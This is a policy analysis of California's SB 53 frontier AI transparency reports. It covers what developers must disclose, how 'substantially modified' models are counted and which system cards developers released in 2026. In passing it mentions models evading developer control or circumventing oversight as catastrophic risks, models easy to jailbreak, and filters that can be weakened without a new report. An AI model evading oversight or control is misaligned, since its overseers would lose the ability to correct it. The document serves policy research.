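# California's SB 53 transparency reports as a record of frontier AI models over time

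## What does SB 53 require developers to publish when they release a model?

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law that requires developers of the most compute-intensive artificial intelligence (AI) models to publish a transparency report whenever they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Its other provisions include protection for whistleblowers inside AI companies and a duty to report serious safety incidents to the state.

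Each report describes one model at one moment. A few years of reports, read in order of release, might show how the models' abilities grew, which dangers developers found and how much outsiders took part in the testing. Whether the reports can show this depends first on what the law requires developers to include.

### Where the law came from

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a broader bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have created a state board for frontier models, required safety protocols before training began, and made developers hire outside auditors. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reproduces, he objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", in effect asking for evidence of how AI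 changes over time.

Newsom then commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish what they know about their own models and independent parties get the means to check it. The report recommended that publication requirements be "informed by clear standards developed by policymakers". In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener expanded a pending bill, SB 53, to carry out the recommendations, according to his press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

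The final text kept the duty to publish but dropped most of the clear standards. Eighteen days before the law was signed, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a "very light-touch approach" and noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". By then, amendments had also removed a requirement for independent audits. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how California is implementing the law, still describes its purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for later policy, and reports that it has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

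### Who has to report, and when

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training for particular purposes), reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) or other material modifications by the developer. For example, a base model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is below the threshold, but if the developer then adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the result is a frontier model.

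Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. Developers must disclose more if they are large frontier developers, meaning that they and their affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A fast-growing company can cross this threshold between two releases, and its later reports must then include material that its earlier ones didn't have to.

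The compute threshold excludes some models that belong in any account of AI progress. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, give the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models fell below the threshold at the time, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable American models. They add that more efficient training could put more capable models below the threshold too. California's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature every year on whether to update the Act's definitions, with the first report due by 1 January 2027, but the threshold stays the same until the Legislature acts on that advice.

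It is also hard to tell which models exceed the law's training-compute threshold. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins cited outside estimates that a few models had crossed it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that no current model had crossed it and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. The first account seems better founded because it refers to estimates for particular companies' models, while the second gives no figures. The disagreement is hard to settle because the law does not require transparency reports to state training compute. As a result, readers cannot always tell whether a published report was required or voluntary, or whether a developer that published none broke the law.

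A developer must publish the transparency report before or when it deploys a model. Under the Act, a developer deploys a model when it lets an outside party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. Sharing a model primarily so that someone can help develop or evaluate it does not count. A company may therefore give a model to outside testers for weeks without publishing a report, which is sensible because the report must summarise assessments that may still be under way.

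Using a model inside the company does not count as deployment either, so a company that uses a model in-house for six months before selling it does not have to publish a transparency report until the sale. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The Act exempts these summaries from the state's public records law.

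### What a report must contain

Section 22757.12(c) of California's Business and Professions Code, which SB 53 added, lists what a transparency report must contain. Every frontier developer must publish seven items, and large ones must also publish four summaries. The right-hand column below is a judgement about how a researcher could record each item and is not part of the law.

| Required content | Who must supply it | How a researcher could record it |
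|---|---|---|
| The developer's website | Every frontier developer | Fixed field: address |
| A means for a person to communicate with the developer | Every frontier developer | Fixed field: type of contact |
| Release date of the model | Every frontier developer | Fixed field: date |
| Languages the model supports | Every frontier developer | Fixed field: list |
| Modalities of output, such as text or images | Every frontier developer | Fixed field: list |
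| Intended uses | Every frontier developer | Free text, possibly sorted into categories |
| Generally applicable restrictions or conditions on use | Every frontier developer | Free text, possibly sorted into categories |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk under the developer's own framework | Large frontier developers | Free text |
| Results of those assessments | Large frontier developers | Free text, sometimes with scores or levels |
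| Extent to which third-party evaluators were involved | Large frontier developers | Free text |
| Other steps taken to fulfil the framework for this model | Large frontier developers | Free text |

Some secondary accounts do not distinguish large frontier developers from other frontier developers. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the risk summaries as a duty of all frontier developers, but the law requires them only from large ones.

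The fixed fields are easy to compare because developers have little room to vary how they report a release date or a list of output modalities. Supported languages are slightly harder to compare because the Act does not define what it means for a model to support a language. A researcher could use these fields to draw a timeline of releases and see, for example, when audio output became common, but the fields contain almost no information about risk.

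The four summaries contain the information an assessor would most want, but the Act does not define "summaries" or specify their form. A developer could report the result of an assessment as a test score, a level on its own scale, or a sentence stating that the risk is acceptable. It could describe the extent of third-party involvement by naming the organisations and listing the tests they ran, or by saying only that outside experts took part. A researcher can code any of these, but doing so requires interpreting the text, and another researcher might code it differently.

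What the summaries cover is narrower than AI risk in general. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
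- it carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes, among other things, risk from information already publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form. Many harms that researchers study, such as biased decisions or unreliable medical advice, would ordinarily fall outside the definition, so a report can omit them and still comply.

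Developers also assess catastrophic risk by their own rules. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a standing document that describes, among other things, its capability thresholds. These are the levels of ability at which the developer treats a model as possibly posing a catastrophic risk. The Legislature required developers to describe how they define and assess these thresholds but did not set any itself. Readers therefore need a developer's framework to understand its statement that a model stayed below a threshold.

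The statute does not require a general account of what the model can do, although some published summaries of the law say it does. Brookings states that a report must summarise the model's capabilities, and *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a client alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists "model capabilities" among the contents. Capability data reach the report mainly through the risk assessments. To judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, a developer has to find out how well it handles the relevant biology, and the summary of results may include the findings. Scores in mathematics, translation or medical diagnosis appear only if the developer chooses to publish them or treats them as evidence of a dangerous ability. The Act encourages, but expressly does not require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

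The law therefore guarantees only a limited record of model capabilities. It covers dangerous capabilities in a few fields, and only for models above the compute threshold from companies above the revenue threshold. Each company decides how much detail to include in its summary.

### System cards, redactions and penalties

A developer can comply by including the required information in a larger document, such as a system card or model card, instead of publishing it separately. System cards are release documents that describe a model's tests, results and safeguards, and several companies published them before the law existed. Using one document spares developers from writing the same thing twice. It also helps researchers, because the required information may then appear alongside voluntary test results.

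The Act lets developers keep using system cards, which can mix required and voluntary material without marking which is which. This makes changes from one report to the next hard to interpret, because if a table of results appears in one card but not the next, the developer may have omitted something the Act requires or stopped publishing something voluntary. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already observed that model cards "vary widely in detail and depth" between developers, and that this can create the false impression that some models are inherently safer than others.

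Developers may redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. They must then describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as the concern behind it permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years. These descriptions help researchers see where some information is missing. The rule probably applies less often than one might expect, because the law requires only summaries, and a developer can leave a detail out of a summary without having to redact it or explain the omission.

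The Act bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they implement and comply with their own frameworks. Statements that are made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. The ban gives the risk sections of a report somewhat more weight as evidence than ordinary marketing. It does not cover capability claims unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as a score on a mathematics test, though other laws on false advertising might.

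A large frontier developer that fails to publish a compliant document, makes a prohibited statement or departs from its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must publish the seven basic items, but the Act sets no civil penalty if they fail to, so their part of the record will probably be less complete.

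Detecting violations is also a problem. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. That seems right for transparency reports, because no provision of the Act requires an agency to review them. California has since legislated separately on AI auditing. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes two bills from the 2026 session, AB 1405 and SB 813, that set up a state-recognised framework for auditors and independent verification organisations.

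### Standardized reporting without a standard form

The Legislature declared in the Act's opening findings that developers already published safety documents voluntarily, but that not all of them reported in a way that was "consistent and sufficient". It concluded that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was required. The Act's operative sections make reporting mandatory but do much less to standardize it.

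The Act contains no template for transparency reports and assigns no agency to write one. It does not require a model identifier, a fixed code that would let readers match a report to an outside test or a later version of the same model. The seven basic items do not include the model's name, though a report would almost certainly give it. Each developer posts its reports on its own website, and no central register collects them. State bodies must send the Legislature three annual reports, the first due around the start of 2027. These cover safety incidents, whistleblower disclosures and the definitions of the covered models and developers, but none has to cover the transparency reports. The Act also does not require developers to keep old reports online.

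There is a reasonable case for not prescribing a detailed format for the reports. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A state form for biological-risk testing, fixed in 2025, might well have required developers to keep using tests that later models passed easily. The argument is much weaker for names, version numbers and the date of a document's last edit, because these do not become obsolete.

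Another California law, AB 2013, gives some idea of what loosely specified disclosure rules produce. It requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), written as the law took effect, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all posted something, at "various levels of detail". OpenAI's document was short and general, and Google issued one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to phones. The paper concludes that disclosures do not necessarily achieve the transparency that lawmakers wanted. The parallel with SB 53 is limited, because AB 2013 concerns data rather than risk and these were first attempts, but a reader could not have compared the three companies' responses to the same law in a table.

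### What a time series needs

A time series is a set of observations of the same kind of thing, made in the same way and ordered by date. The Act never mentions time series, but we can say fairly precisely from its text what the reports would need to form one: stable units, stable measures, known gaps and preserved originals.

A record has stable units if each entry covers the same kind of object. Each SB 53 report covers a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of one, and the Act leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides that a modification is substantial. If two companies decide differently, one company's report may cover a year of changes and another's a month, so the number of reports will not measure comparable steps.

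Comparing models over time also requires that the measures stay the same, or that the developer test an old model and a new one in the same way so that readers can connect the two scales. The basic fields easily meet this condition. The risk results may not, because a developer can revise its framework, including its thresholds. When it makes a material change, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. This requirement puts a date on the change but does not oblige the developer to assess earlier models again under the new rules.

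Gaps in the record are less harmful when readers know where they are and why they exist. A report may be missing because the model fell below the compute threshold, the company used it only internally, or the developer failed to comply. A risk summary may be missing only because the developer was too small to be required to publish one. The Act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, and readers may be unable to tell when this has happened. Redactions are the best-documented gaps because developers must describe them. There is no official list of models that readers can use to check whether any are missing entirely.

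Researchers tracking models over time need each report as it stood on the day of release. Developers often have good reasons to correct a report later, but replacing the original changes the historical record. The Act specifies when a developer must publish a report, but it does not specify how long the report must stay up or require the developer to mark later edits. Its five-year retention rule applies only to redacted information, which the developer keeps in its own files.

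## When does a changed model need a new report?

SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new frontier model and each "substantially modified version" of an existing one, but the Act defines neither "new" nor "substantially modified". Companies often change their models by training them further, tuning them for particular jobs, building smaller versions and adjusting the filters around them. Anyone reading the reports as a series needs to know which of these changes lead to a new report, because that determines which versions of a model each report represents.

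### What the Act leaves to each developer

The Act's definitions section, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not define "substantially modified". Section 22757.12(a)(6) instead requires each large frontier developer to describe in its framework how it determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified versions, but they don't need a framework, so they don't have to explain how they decide which versions qualify.

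A large developer must comply with its own framework, which gives it a reason to keep any rule it writes there loose. Suppose one company promises a new report whenever a model's score on a cyberattack test rises by ten points, and another promises one after any "significant" change. Anyone who saw the scores could tell if the first company had broken its promise, but the second could nearly always argue that a change was not significant.

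The Act's definition of how to count training compute refers to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The word "other" suggests that the Legislature regarded fine-tuning as a material modification. This is only weak support for requiring a separate report for every fine-tuned version, because the Legislature chose a different word, "substantially", for the reporting duty and probably meant something more demanding by it.

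The Act also does not specify which earlier version a changed model should be compared with. A company might release ten updates in a year, none of them a substantial change from the one before, and end the year with a very different model. It would never have to report if it compared each update with the previous version, but it would have to report at some point during the year if it compared each one with the last version it reported on.

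No agency has the job of settling these questions. The Department of Technology's annual advice on the Act's definitions does not have to cover them. A court might interpret the phrase if the Attorney General sued a company for failing to report. The same wording also triggers reports under Illinois's frontier AI act, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

### OpenAI's rule

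OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May, explains how the company's practices meet California and EU requirements. It serves as OpenAI's frontier AI framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act.

In Section 4, OpenAI treats California's transparency report and the EU's "Safety and Security Model Report" as the same document, and says it publishes details in system cards or other reporting when a model launches. Its rule for updating a model report covers only models "subject to the EU AI Act". OpenAI will update the report for such a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Its examples are a material change in capabilities through further post-training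 (training after the initial run), new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

OpenAI also promises to decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable frontier models. It will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code. Although the last exception depends on the EU code, OpenAI does not expressly limit the six-monthly check to models covered by EU law.

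OpenAI's framework contains no separate test for California and does not use the phrase "substantially modified". Section 7 explains when OpenAI will revise the framework itself, which section 22757.12(a)(6) also requires, but does not cover changed models.

OpenAI may intend the EU rule to cover California too. The lack of a California test might make little practical difference for a model it sells in both places. Read literally, though, the framework has no such rule for a model that OpenAI offers in California but not in the EU, or in California first.

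Even if OpenAI's EU rule applies everywhere, its test differs from the Act's. Under SB 53, the test is whether the model has changed substantially, while under OpenAI's rule it is whether the risks are still acceptable for the reasons the company gave before. A much more capable version with much stronger safeguards could count as a substantial modification under the Act and still not require an update under OpenAI's rule. The Act also requires a report before or at deployment, whereas OpenAI says it will update a report after completing a risk assessment, without tying the update to a release date.

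### Other developers' frameworks

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced that its Frontier Compliance Framework would be its compliance document for the law and that its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Any binding rule on substantial modification therefore belongs in the compliance framework. Anthropic revised that framework three times between March and July 2026. Its changelog, reproduced in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), lists changes to risk tiers and terminology but none to how the company identifies a substantially modified model.

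Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had an unusually specific rule for when to reassess a model. It promised a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably better on automated tests in risky fields, which it defined as a fourfold or greater increase in "effective compute", a measure that adjusts training compute for better methods. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements also triggered an assessment, so a series of small updates could not go unassessed indefinitely. Version 3.0 replaced this rule with risk reports every three to six months. The South Korean company Naver dropped a comparable rule in July 2026, under which a sixfold increase in performance brought forward the next quarterly assessment.

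These rules governed when a company tested a model, and a test does not necessarily lead to a public report. But they show that a developer can set a numerical threshold for how much change matters. Doing so is still difficult. Anthropic measured accumulated fine-tuning in calendar time because it had no metric for the size of the improvements.

Google also describes its commitments in terms of testing. Google DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* commits the company to detecting dangerous capability levels "throughout the model lifecycle". That covers modified models as well as new ones, but it does not establish when Google will publish a new report.

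Most of the large developers changed their frameworks during the Act's first year. The table draws on Zhu's collection of frameworks up to September 2026.

| Developer | Framework | Versions dated 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | None (the only version dates from February 2025) |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | 2 March, 8 June, 24 July |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 April |
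| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 7 April |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 June |

Amazon wrote its framework seven months before Newsom signed SB 53, so it cannot have drafted the text to answer section 22757.12(a)(6). xAI (2025) stated in its December 2025 framework that the document complied with the Act, and xAI (2026) issued a new version six months later. For every company in the table except Amazon, models released in January and August 2026 fell under different versions of its framework. A revision may have left a company's rule on modified models unchanged, but a researcher has to check the version in force on each release date to find out.

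### The European unit

The EU counts models differently. Under the European Commission's guidelines, quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model's lifecycle starts when its large pre-training run begins, the initial stage in which it learns from a broad body of data. Whatever the company later develops from that run is part of the same model "rather than giving rise to new models", so a coding version and three point releases can all be one model.

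The company then keeps its assessment of that model up to date. METR, which evaluates frontier models, wrote its example framework to show what compliance with the EU code might look like, but warns that the framework may not fully comply. Under the framework, a developer does a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market and again whenever the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies, configuration or access to tools materially change. The developer also reassesses its most capable models at least every six months, with three exceptions much like OpenAI's.

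OpenAI's version is looser than METR's example, which requires a full assessment every six months. OpenAI promises only to decide whether an update is needed. METR's first exception applies only if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have all stayed the same since the last report, while OpenAI's requires only that capabilities have not materially changed. If a model gained access to customers' email accounts but no new skills, OpenAI could skip the six-monthly update under its own wording but not under METR's. OpenAI's separate rule on integrations might still apply if the change materially increased risk.

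The European unit has a clear starting point, unlike "substantially modified". But it is harder for outsiders to use, because SB 53 does not require a transparency report to identify a model's pre-training run. It can also group products with very different abilities, since a company may greatly improve a model after pre-training. The EU updates would not necessarily fill gaps in the public record either, because developers send their model reports to the EU's AI Office, and METR's example provides for public summaries only "as necessary".

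### Counting the same releases under different rules

An invented example shows how much the unit matters. A company puts out the five releases below in one year, and all of its models exceed the compute threshold. The company could treat a modification as substantial if further training improves the model's score on any test of dangerous capabilities (the broad rule), or only if the model reaches a higher risk tier (the narrow rule). None of the modified versions reaches a higher tier.

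| Date | Release | SB 53, broad rule | SB 53, narrow rule | EU unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Model A, from pre-training run 1 | Report | Report | New model |
| 20 March | Model A.1, trained further and better at finding software flaws | Report | No report | Same model, probable update |
| 10 May | Model A-Code, tuned for programming and better still at finding flaws | Report | No report | Same model, probable update |
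| 1 August | Model A.1 with a new output filter and the same name | No report | No report | Same model, update if the risk is no longer acceptable |
| 10 December | Model B, from pre-training run 2 | Report | Report | New model |
| Total | | 4 reports | 2 reports | 2 models |

The narrow rule and the EU unit happen to give the same total here. If Model A.1 had reached a higher risk tier, the narrow rule would have required three reports, but the EU count would still have been two models.

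Suppose the company scores its models on a cyberattack test, and Models A, A.1, A-Code and B get 40, 48, 55 and 70 points. The average gain from one report to the next is 10 points under the broad rule and 30 under the narrow rule, although the models and their scores are the same. A researcher who compared two companies by their progress per report could conclude that one was advancing three times as fast when it had only written a narrower rule. Measuring progress per month avoids this problem, since both series show a gain of 30 points in just under eleven months. But a reader of the narrow series still could not tell that half of the gain came before June.

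### Point releases, smaller siblings and coding variants

A version number is weak evidence of whether a change was substantial, because the company chooses the number. Large developers often publish safety results for point releases. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to models through an API (an interface for other software) and found that six published safety comparisons between successive versions. For example, Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reports changes relative to Gemini 3 Pro. Some companies published similar documents voluntarily before the Act, so these publications do not establish that the companies considered the changes legally substantial.

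Whether a smaller version of a frontier model is itself a frontier model under the Act may depend on how it was made. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that OpenAI has described its "mini" and "nano" models as smaller, faster variants of its flagship models. One way to make such a model is to cut down a large model and train it further. The Act's definition appears to count the compute that went into the original, so the small model is a frontier model even if it is much weaker. Another way is to train a small model from scratch on text that the large one generated. The small model's own training may then fall well below 10^26 operations, and the Act does not address whether the larger model's compute counts. Two small models with the same abilities could therefore have different reporting duties, and readers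 could not tell why from the models' names.

Of these three kinds of release, a coding variant has the strongest case for its own report. The developer has trained the model further, and that training counts toward the compute total. The variant also has different intended uses, which every report must include. Programming skill bears directly on cyber risk. OpenAI's second cyber tier, for example, includes models that can automate the discovery and exploitation of important software vulnerabilities. A developer could still reasonably decide against a report if the tuning mainly changed how the model formats code and the model did no better on cyber tests.

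### Changes under an unchanged name

Companies can also replace a model without changing its name. Software developers often request a model by an alias, a general name that the company can point at a newer version. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" pointed to a succession of models across ten documented releases in nineteen months. All nine companies in their sample also offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a central list of the version each alias currently pointed to. None of the seven companies with both an API and a chatbot disclosed which dated version its chatbot was running.

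SB 53 does not exempt these replacements. Customers are using the new version whatever it is called, so the company must publish a report if that version is substantially modified. But outsiders may not notice the change, and if they do, they may not know whether the company retrained the model or only altered its instructions.

Even a detailed report can leave it unclear which version of a model was tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while its API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Abraham and Bucknall found that the card did not specify which dated version produced the results. Anthropic came closest to specifying the version, stating that it had run the evaluations for Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released version. But some of its dangerous-capability figures were the highest scores from several internal versions, including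 some without safeguards. No company in the sample gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one in the report.

A change to safeguards alone is harder to classify. A company might add or remove a filter that blocks questions about pathogens but leave the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, unchanged. The Act defines a frontier model by the compute used to train it and refers separately to combining a model with "other software". The more natural reading is that a filter is other software, so changing it does not modify the model. But the Act also defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which might include the filter.

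If the first reading is right, a company could weaken a safeguard described in its transparency report without having to publish a new report. OpenAI's rule for models under EU law covers some of these cases, because removing an important filter could undermine OpenAI's reasons for accepting the risk. Adding a filter would not undermine them, so a record built on that rule would tend to miss improvements to safeguards while still showing when they got worse.

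Safeguards on the same model can also differ between sellers. Abraham and Bucknall report that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's GPT-5 models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. SB 53 requires the company that trained the model to report on it, so OpenAI's report may not describe what Azure customers use.

### Two products on one model

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is generally available, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

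Under the European definition, both products are one model because they come from the same pre-training run. They are probably also one frontier model under SB 53 if safeguards count as other software. Restricting access to Mythos doesn't change the reporting duty, because letting even one outside customer use a model counts as deploying it. A single report could cover both products, but some required items, such as restrictions on use, would need a separate answer for each.

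Recording the two names as separate models would count one advance twice, but recording only the shared model would omit the difference in safeguards, which matters for risk. Safeguards could also affect test results. If Fable's filters block a request for help with a cyberattack and Mythos answers it, Fable will score lower although the underlying model is equally capable. A later reader who compared Fable 5.2 with an older model tested without filters might wrongly conclude that cyber ability had fallen. The most sensible approach is to count one model with two deployments and record which safeguards were active for each result.

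### Models used only inside the company

A model that a company uses only internally never enters the public series of reports, however capable it is. Large developers send summaries of the risks from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. The office's annual report does not have to include anything from these summaries.

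Developers also largely decide what the summaries contain. Charnock and colleagues found that neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice specifies what information about internal deployments companies should disclose or make public. The code does require a model report to describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models. OpenAI's framework applies to internally deployed models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

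Companies use some internal models for important work. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that Mythos was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", and cite OpenAI's statement that its researchers used its coding system, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Anthropic also published detailed benchmark results for Mythos before its release, so voluntary disclosure can fill part of the gap. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report internal models' scores on public benchmarks after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

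Some internal models never reach customers, for instance because a better one replaces them before release. The others enter the record only when they are released, even if the company has already used them for months to help build their successors. This delay can vary between companies and over time, so a sudden jump in the reports might reflect faster progress, or only that a company kept its previous model internal for longer.

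## What have developers published, and do the reports share a format?

Between January and early November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published release documents for more than thirty models, mostly titled "system card" or "model card". SB 53 does not require developers to state which documents are the reports required by the law, so a researcher first has to work out which ones count.

### The record since January

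The table covers the main general-purpose models. Its Anthropic entries come from the 2 October version of Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), a web page that summarises each model in a table. The Google entries come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards* and the cards themselves. OpenAI posts its cards on its *Deployment safety* site, often without dates, so some of the dates come from press reports. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* compares release documents from four developers, including Meta's document for its Muse Spark model.

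| Developer | Models | Document | Dates in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | System card and hub table for each | Released February |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 | System card and hub table for each | Released April |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | System card and hub table | Released May |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 | One shared card, two hub tables | Released June |
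| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 | System card and hub table | Released June |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | System card and hub table | Released July |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 | One shared card, two hub tables | Released September |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | System card and hub table for each | Released September |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | System card and hub table | Released October |
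| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | Safety report | Released by 10 February |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Thinking | System card | Released some weeks before GPT-5.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | System card | Released by 24 April |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Instant | System card | Card published 5 May |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna | One card for the preview, another for the release | In use by July |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Safety overview and system card | Release and overview both 3 September |
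| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Card for Luna, later updates for both | Updates in October |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra | Addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card | No date listed |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber | System card | No date listed |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Model card | Card published February |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Model card | Card published May |
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Model card | Card published July |
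| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Model card | Card updated 2 September |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Model card | Card updated 13 October |
| Google | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | Model card | Card updated 5 November |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Safety & Preparedness Report | In use by July |

The table does not cover Microsoft, Amazon or xAI, which may have published reports. It also omits Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out after the October version of the hub.

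Every model in the table has a document, which was almost inevitable because the table draws mainly on lists of documents. To find missing reports, a researcher would need a separate list of releases and would have to check that each model name was real. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) states that there is no GPT-5.4 Instant, so someone who assumed that every version number had an Instant model would look for a report on a model that never existed.

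A model without a report may fall below the compute threshold, which outsiders usually cannot check. Shen and Lim, in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, plot training compute for models released up to 2025 against the legal threshold, but the figures are estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Conversely, Google's list of cards includes speech and image models, and OpenAI's includes an image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material. Such a classifier is hardly general in its output, so counting every card would overstate the number of SB 53 reports.

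The dates rarely show whether a report was on time. Anthropic's tables give only the month of release, and Google's index has a single column for the date a card was "published or updated". GPT-6 Astra is an exception. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) dates the start of the release to 3 September, and ConductAtlas's copy of an OpenAI web page lists the company's safety overview under the same date.

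GPT-5.6 has two plausible report dates. At the US government's request, OpenAI began with a preview for a small group of trusted partners. It published one card for the preview and another for the wider release. If the partners were mainly using the model rather than evaluating it, the preview was a deployment under SB 53, and the law's deadline applied to the first card. The second card is probably the better source for final test results, since OpenAI continued testing during the preview.

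### Which document is the record?

OpenAI treats California's transparency report as the same thing as its "Safety and Security Model Report". It says it "also" publishes details in system cards or other reporting, which suggests that the report is a separate document. However, the recent titles on OpenAI's safety site are all system cards, model cards, addenda and updates. The site links to "transparency reports", but those cover data requests, content moderation and child safety.

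One possible explanation is that the Model Report is mainly the document OpenAI sends to the EU's AI Office, and that the system card fulfils its duty in California. If so, the system card is the record for researchers. OpenAI could remove the doubt by confirming this in each card.

Google DeepMind splits its record differently, publishing full evaluation results and its plans for reducing risks in separate safety reports and only summarising them in model cards. A researcher who collected only the model cards would have the basic items but much less of the risk evidence.

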